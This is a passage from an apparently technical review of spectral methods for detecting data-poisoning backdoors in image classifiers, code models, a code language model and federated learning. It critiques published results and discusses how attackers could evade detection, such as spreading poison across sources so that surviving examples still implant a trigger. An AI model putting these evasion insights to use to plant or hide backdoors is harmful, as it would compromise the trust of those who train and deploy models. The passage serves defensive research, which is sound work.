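
At a shift of 60σ, a defender could identify each poisoned document by its distance from the mean, without using an eigenvalue. In this idealised model, a shift of about 24σ is enough to put a typical poisoned document further out than every clean one. Pooling evidence in a covariance matrix helps when many examples each have a small shift, but 250 poisoned documents among 156 million are too few for that. Distances from the mean vary much more for real documents than for Gaussian vectors, so checking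 them would work less well in practice than this calculation suggests.

The comparison also assumes that the shift, measured in standard deviations of the clean data, stays the same as models and datasets grow, which nobody appears to have tested. A larger model might amplify the trigger more, and doubling or tripling the shift would cancel the effect of a 20-fold increase in data. Souly and colleagues planted documents containing gibberish, which might produce an unusually large shift. A backdoor that triggered fluent but harmful text would probably be harder to find.

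Finally, the calculation treats the whole training set as one group. In image classification, labels divide the data into classes, and the poison is in one of them. Training text has no such labels, but a defender could divide it by source or topic. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one group of 100,000, the critical shift would drop from about 60σ to 9.5σ. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison across many sources, so that no group contained enough of it to produce a separate eigenvalue.

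## Evaluations on other attacks, language models and code models

Spectral detectors usually performed worse in other researchers' tests than in the original papers. The spectral-signature filter found almost no poison in an early image test, and in a 2026 comparison covering ten attacks it caught less than half of the poison on average. In several tests on code models it removed more than 90% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor sometimes survived. Few of these studies tested why a detector failed, so most of the explanations are guesses, either by the researchers or based on the theory.

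### Two early tests on images

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, ran the spectral-signature filter against a clean-label attack on ImageNet. For each of ten class pairs, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the target class and trained a classifier to tell the two classes apart. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98% on images without the trigger but fell to 44% on triggered images. They then ran the filter on the target class alone and flagged the 135 highest-scoring of its 900 images. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 was poisoned. In the other two, the filter caught 8 and 55 of the 100 poisoned images.

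Saha and colleagues believe the filter failed because the poisoned and clean images were not well separated, citing a two-dimensional plot of one pair. They did not test this explanation, and a small shift between the two groups cannot fully account for the result, because flagging images at random would catch about 15 poisoned ones in each pair. The filter caught none in eight pairs, which suggests that the top eigenvector followed natural variation among the target images, as it seems to have done in the CIFAR-10 tests by Hayase and colleagues.

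Class size was probably not the problem. With 100 poisoned images among 900 and a representation of 4,096 entries, the critical shift under the equal-variance model is 4.6σ, close to the 4.4σ of the deer class. The training method may have mattered more. Saha and colleagues trained only the final layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, so this training could not amplify the trigger in the layers below.

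*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested spectral signatures and SPECTRE on distilled data. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. A network trained on those images performs nearly as well as one trained on the original set, or at least much better than one would expect from so few images. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in distilled versions of four image collections, using all 16 combinations of collection, two network architectures and two distillation methods.

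In 11 of the 16, the poisoned images had a lower average spectral-signature score than the clean ones, so a filter that deleted the highest scores would tend to remove clean images. SPECTRE's accuracy at identifying poisoned images ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 61%. Liu and colleagues gave it equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, so guessing would have been right about half the time. They concluded that SPECTRE was not a reliable defence against their attack.

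They plotted SPECTRE's scores for a data set where it worked and one where it didn't, but the plots don't explain why it failed. The test broke at least two of the method's assumptions. By default, the distilled sets had only ten images per class, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in more than a handful of dimensions. And when half the images are poisoned, a robust estimator has no clean majority to rely on. Spectral-signature scores also stop being useful at that share, as they did in Tamang's tests. SPECTRE's poor results on distilled data are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a class of thousands of images with a small poisoned minority.

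### Ten attacks on unbalanced data

More recently, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, covered many more attacks and compared their own detector with 12 others, including spectral signatures and activation clustering but not SPECTRE. They used versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was larger than the other nine. The attacker took images from the small classes, added a trigger and labelled them as the large class. Without a defence, all ten attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

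The table shows averages over the ten attacks. "Flagged" is the share of clean images that each method wrongly called poisoned.

| Method | Poison caught, large class twice the size | Clean flagged | Poison caught, large class 100 times the size | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 43% | 6% | 24% | 8% |
| Activation clustering | 37% | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| RPP | 91% | 11% | 71% | 13% |

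RPP measures how much adding random noise to an image changes a model's prediction. It has an advantage over the other two methods in the table because it sets its threshold using 100 images known to be clean.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. With the milder imbalance, spectral signatures caught 40% to 62% of the poisoned images for seven attacks but only 8% to 16% for the other three. A detector that picks images at random would flag poisoned and clean images at the same rate. For the Narcissus attack, the filter flagged 8.3% of the poisoned images and 7.7% of the clean ones, so it did little better than chance. For the adaptive patch and adaptive blend attacks, it flagged poisoned images about four times as often as clean ones, so its scores still contained some information about those attacks, though not enough to remove the backdoor.

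Lin and colleagues attribute the general decline under severe imbalance to the methods' dependence on statistics of whole classes or of the whole data set. They argue that large classes dominate these statistics, while small classes give noisy ones. This explanation doesn't fit spectral signatures very well, because the filter examines one class at a time and the poisoned class was the large one. If that class kept its 5,000 images throughout, the filter had as many clean examples under severe imbalance as under mild.

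The number of poisoned images may be a better explanation. With 5,000 images in the large class, the training set shrinks from 27,500 images to 5,450 as the imbalance grows. If the attacker poisons 0.3% of the training set, a rate Lin and colleagues use in some of their other experiments, the number of poisoned images falls from about 82 to 16. This drop would more than double the critical shift. The smaller training set might also have given the network worse representations. An experiment that held the number of poisoned images fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

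### Spectral signatures on code models

A backdoor in a code model could make it write insecure programs or describe dangerous ones as safe. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write short summaries of Python functions. Planted training examples taught the models to say that any function containing the trigger loads safely from disk.

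Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had earlier adapted spectral signatures to code. They got the best results from the outputs of the encoder and attention layer, and found that scoring examples along ten or more singular vectors worked better than using only the top one. Le and colleagues did not compare layers. They varied three other choices:

- the number of singular vectors k, from 1 to 50
- the model that produced the representations, either CodeBERT or CodeT5
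- the share of the training data deleted, either 10% or 15%.

Each of the 28 settings was tested against nine attacks, which used three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The triggers were fixed (always the same), grammatical (partly random) or adaptive (different for each function). Without a defence, all nine attacks worked every time.

The next table shows attack success after filtering and retraining. The usual setting, also used in earlier studies, is k = 10 with 1.5 times as many examples deleted as the attacker planted.

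| Trigger | Setting | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Usual | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Fixed | Best found | 0% | 28% | 42% |
| Grammatical | Usual | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Grammatical | Best found | 0% | 4% | 99% |
| Adaptive | Usual | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Adaptive | Best found | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The usual setting blocked four of the nine attacks completely, and a different setting did better against the other five. But a defender couldn't expect to match the best results, because Le and colleagues chose each best setting after retraining the model and measuring how often the attack still worked, which requires knowing the trigger.

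The table seems to contradict the theory, which predicts that more poison makes a stronger spike and is therefore easier to find. This may be because attack success depends on how much poison remains, not on the share the filter catches. To reduce the poison to 0.1% of the original training set, a filter has to catch 90% of it when the attacker planted 1%, but 99% when the attacker planted 10%. Every setting in the search also deleted at least 10% of the data. At 1% poisoning, that is at least ten times the number of poisoned examples, so even a fairly inaccurate score could catch nearly all of them.

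Le and colleagues' figures support this reading. For the three attacks with 5% poisoning, the best settings that deleted 15% of the data must have removed between 94% and 97% of the poison. The fixed trigger had the least poison left, at 0.17% of the remaining examples, but it still worked 28% of the time. In Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, leaving 57 of 250 poisoned images in the training set did almost no harm.

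### How many singular vectors to use

The number of singular vectors, k, mattered most when there was little poison. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when k was 3 or less, but 11% of the time when it was 10 or more. The theory predicts this if the poison produces a real spike that ranks below several natural directions, since the filter then needs more singular vectors to detect it.

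Le and colleagues report that a small k works better at 5% and 10% poisoning, but the evidence is weak. The average success rates were 76% for small k and 82% for large k at 5% poisoning, and 90% and 92% at 10%, with confidence intervals extending 6 to 12 points on either side. Of the two encoders, CodeBERT did better against fixed and grammatical triggers and CodeT5 did better against adaptive ones, but neither was better overall. Most of these averages also had wide confidence intervals.

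Le and colleagues also compared the poisoned functions that the filter missed in the adaptive attack with those it caught. At all three poisoning rates, the missed functions were longer on average with CodeBERT and shorter with CodeT5. They suggest that ordinary properties of code, such as length and complexity, strongly affect the representations, which leads the filter to mistake clean functions for poisoned ones. This explanation, another case of natural variation hiding the poison, seems plausible, but the study only compared averages. A direct test would check whether the top singular vectors line up with function length.

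Researchers often report a filter's recall, the share of the poison it catches, because measuring attack success requires retraining the model for each setting. Across all the study's experiments, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of kept examples that were clean. Le and colleagues therefore recommend reporting that share instead.

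This makes sense when comparing attacks of different sizes, for the reason already given, but it is harder to understand within a single poisoning rate. If two settings delete the same number of examples from the same data, the one that removes more poisoned examples also leaves cleaner data, so both measures rank the settings the same way. Yet at 5% poisoning, where the settings deleted either 10% or 15% of the data, the reported correlations are −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the cleanliness of the kept data. A difference that large is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. Both measures also require a list of the poisoned examples, so they can help researchers but not a defender choosing a setting.

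### A language model with 1.5 billion parameters

Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent language model for code. They poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data and compared k = 10 with k = 50.

| Trigger | Attack success, k = 10 | Attack success, k = 50 | Clean share of kept data, k = 10 | Clean share of kept data, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 25% | 12.5% | 99.9555% | 99.9557% |
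| Grammatical | 100% | 50% | 99.9568% | 99.9568% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% | 99.9076% | 99.9176% |

Using more singular vectors seems to halve the success of two attacks, but the improvement may be chance. For the grammatical trigger, the clean share of the kept data didn't change, so using more vectors did not remove more poison. The success rates are also suspiciously round and could come from as few as eight test examples.

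The last two columns imply that the filter caught more than 90% of the poison in all six cases, and about 96% for the adaptive and grammatical triggers. The detector worked well by the standards of the image experiments, and none of the theory's conditions for detection seems to have failed. The backdoor survived because the few poisoned examples left were enough to implant it. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to backdoor a language model.

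A defender fine-tuning a language model may therefore need to remove a much larger share of the poison than one training an image classifier. That is difficult, because a visible eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart for the defender to catch 99% of the poison.

### Spectral scores in federated learning

Some recent defences use spectral scores as part of a larger system. In *SCRUB-FL*, each participant in federated learning runs both a spectral filter and activation clustering on its own data, then trains a small generative network on the examples that either method flags. The server combines these networks and, after training, uses their output to make the shared model unlearn the backdoor.

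The paper reports tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, of whom 20% to 40% were malicious. The next table gives averages over nine conditions, including versions of the system with one of the two detectors switched off.

| Version | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82% | 98% |
| Clustering only | 71% | 5.8% |
| Spectral scores only | 77% | 5.3% |
| Both | 78% | 4.0% |

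Without spectral scores, the system still removed nearly all of the backdoor, but accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. The paper concludes that spectral scores identify suspicious examples more precisely, so the generative networks learn a better approximation of the trigger. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how many poisoned examples either detector found. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because for one condition the text gives an accuracy of 38.08% without spectral scores, while the table gives 69.08%.

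There is a reason to doubt that the spectral filter found much poison. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each participant had about 500. Malicious participants poisoned 30% of their images, or about 150. In the attack with a single target, these would join roughly 50 real images of the target class, and about three quarters of that class would be poisoned. (The actual shares varied, because the participants had different mixtures of classes.)

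The filter flags examples whose projection is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class mean. If the shift is much larger than the noise, a poisoned group that makes up a fraction ε of the class lies (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from the mean, and the standard deviation is √(ε(1−ε))‖Δ‖. The group can therefore pass the cutoff only if

1−ε > 1.5√(ε(1−ε)),

which means that ε must be below about 31%. At 75%, the poisoned images are the normal ones as far as the filter is concerned, and it can flag only clean images. Activation clustering flags the smaller of two clusters, so it would probably make the same mistake. The paper's formula also leaves out the squaring that Tran and colleagues used. Since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, the filter might miss even a small poisoned group if it falls on the negative side.

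Attack success still fell from 98% to 4%, so the forgetting step may not need accurate detection. That step also trains the model on 500 clean, correctly labeled images, which could weaken a backdoor by itself. The ablation has no version with both detectors off, so it can't show how much either contributes to removing the backdoor.

### Training data without class labels

Many large training sets have no classes to inspect one at a time. For example, the code summaries in Le and colleagues' study are free text, so there is no obvious way to divide the functions by label.

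Pooling everything into one group hurts detection in two ways. First, it dilutes the poison. If a defender pooled all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the 250 poisoned trucks would be in a set of 50,250 images, and the critical shift would rise from 4.4σ to 7.6σ.

The second problem is that differences between classes now count as natural variation. If the means of the ten classes all lie a distance D apart, they add a variance of D²/20 in each of nine directions, while the poison adds only about 0.005‖Δ‖² along the shift. The shift would have to be about 3.2D long to produce the largest eigenvalue, or 32σ if the class means are 10σ apart. A shorter shift perpendicular to the class differences could still produce a separate eigenvalue, but that eigenvalue would rank tenth at best, and a filter that used only the top eigenvector would miss the poison.

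This may be why Le and colleagues needed ten or more singular vectors at 1% poisoning. A body of text or code has many more natural groups than CIFAR-10, including topics, authors, languages and formats, so the poison direction could rank much lower than tenth. In theory, whitening would fix this, but Le and colleagues tested only spectral signatures, not SPECTRE.

Forecasting models raise a similar problem. They train on records of traffic, weather or electricity use, where each example is a stretch of time and the target is what happened next. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, TimeGuard, which adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting. Methods that filter whole examples helped little when the attacker had poisoned only some of the channels, such as a subset of the traffic sensors, reportedly because the clean channels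 dilute the signal. This result concerns example filters in general, so it is only indirect evidence about spectral ones.

Under the equal-variance model, noise from the unpoisoned channels alone would weaken detection only mildly. The critical shift grows with the fourth root of the dimension, so inspecting all the channels when only 30% are poisoned raises it by about 35%. Natural variation in the unpoisoned channels could weaken detection more, since traffic and electricity use have strong daily cycles.

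Obioma and colleagues account for the daily cycles by comparing each stretch of data with the same time of day on other dates. Their method, SafeTime, looks for targets that recur more often than this comparison would predict. It identified 99.8% of the attacked channels in their tests, though it also flagged 16 channels when the data were clean. SafeTime doesn't use a covariance spectrum, but it suggests that a spectral detector without class labels might use another grouping that accounts for most of the natural variation, such as the source or topic of a document.

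In all of these evaluations, the researchers planted the poison themselves, so they could count what a detector missed. They often also specified which class to inspect or how much to delete. The results therefore don't show how often spectral screening would catch a real attacker in a deployed system. Field evidence would be harder to interpret, because a company that deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains its model does not learn whether any of them were malicious. To confirm a detection, someone would have to trace the flagged examples to a common source or show that they share a working trigger. If nobody finds anything suspicious, the data may be clean, or the detector may have missed the attack.
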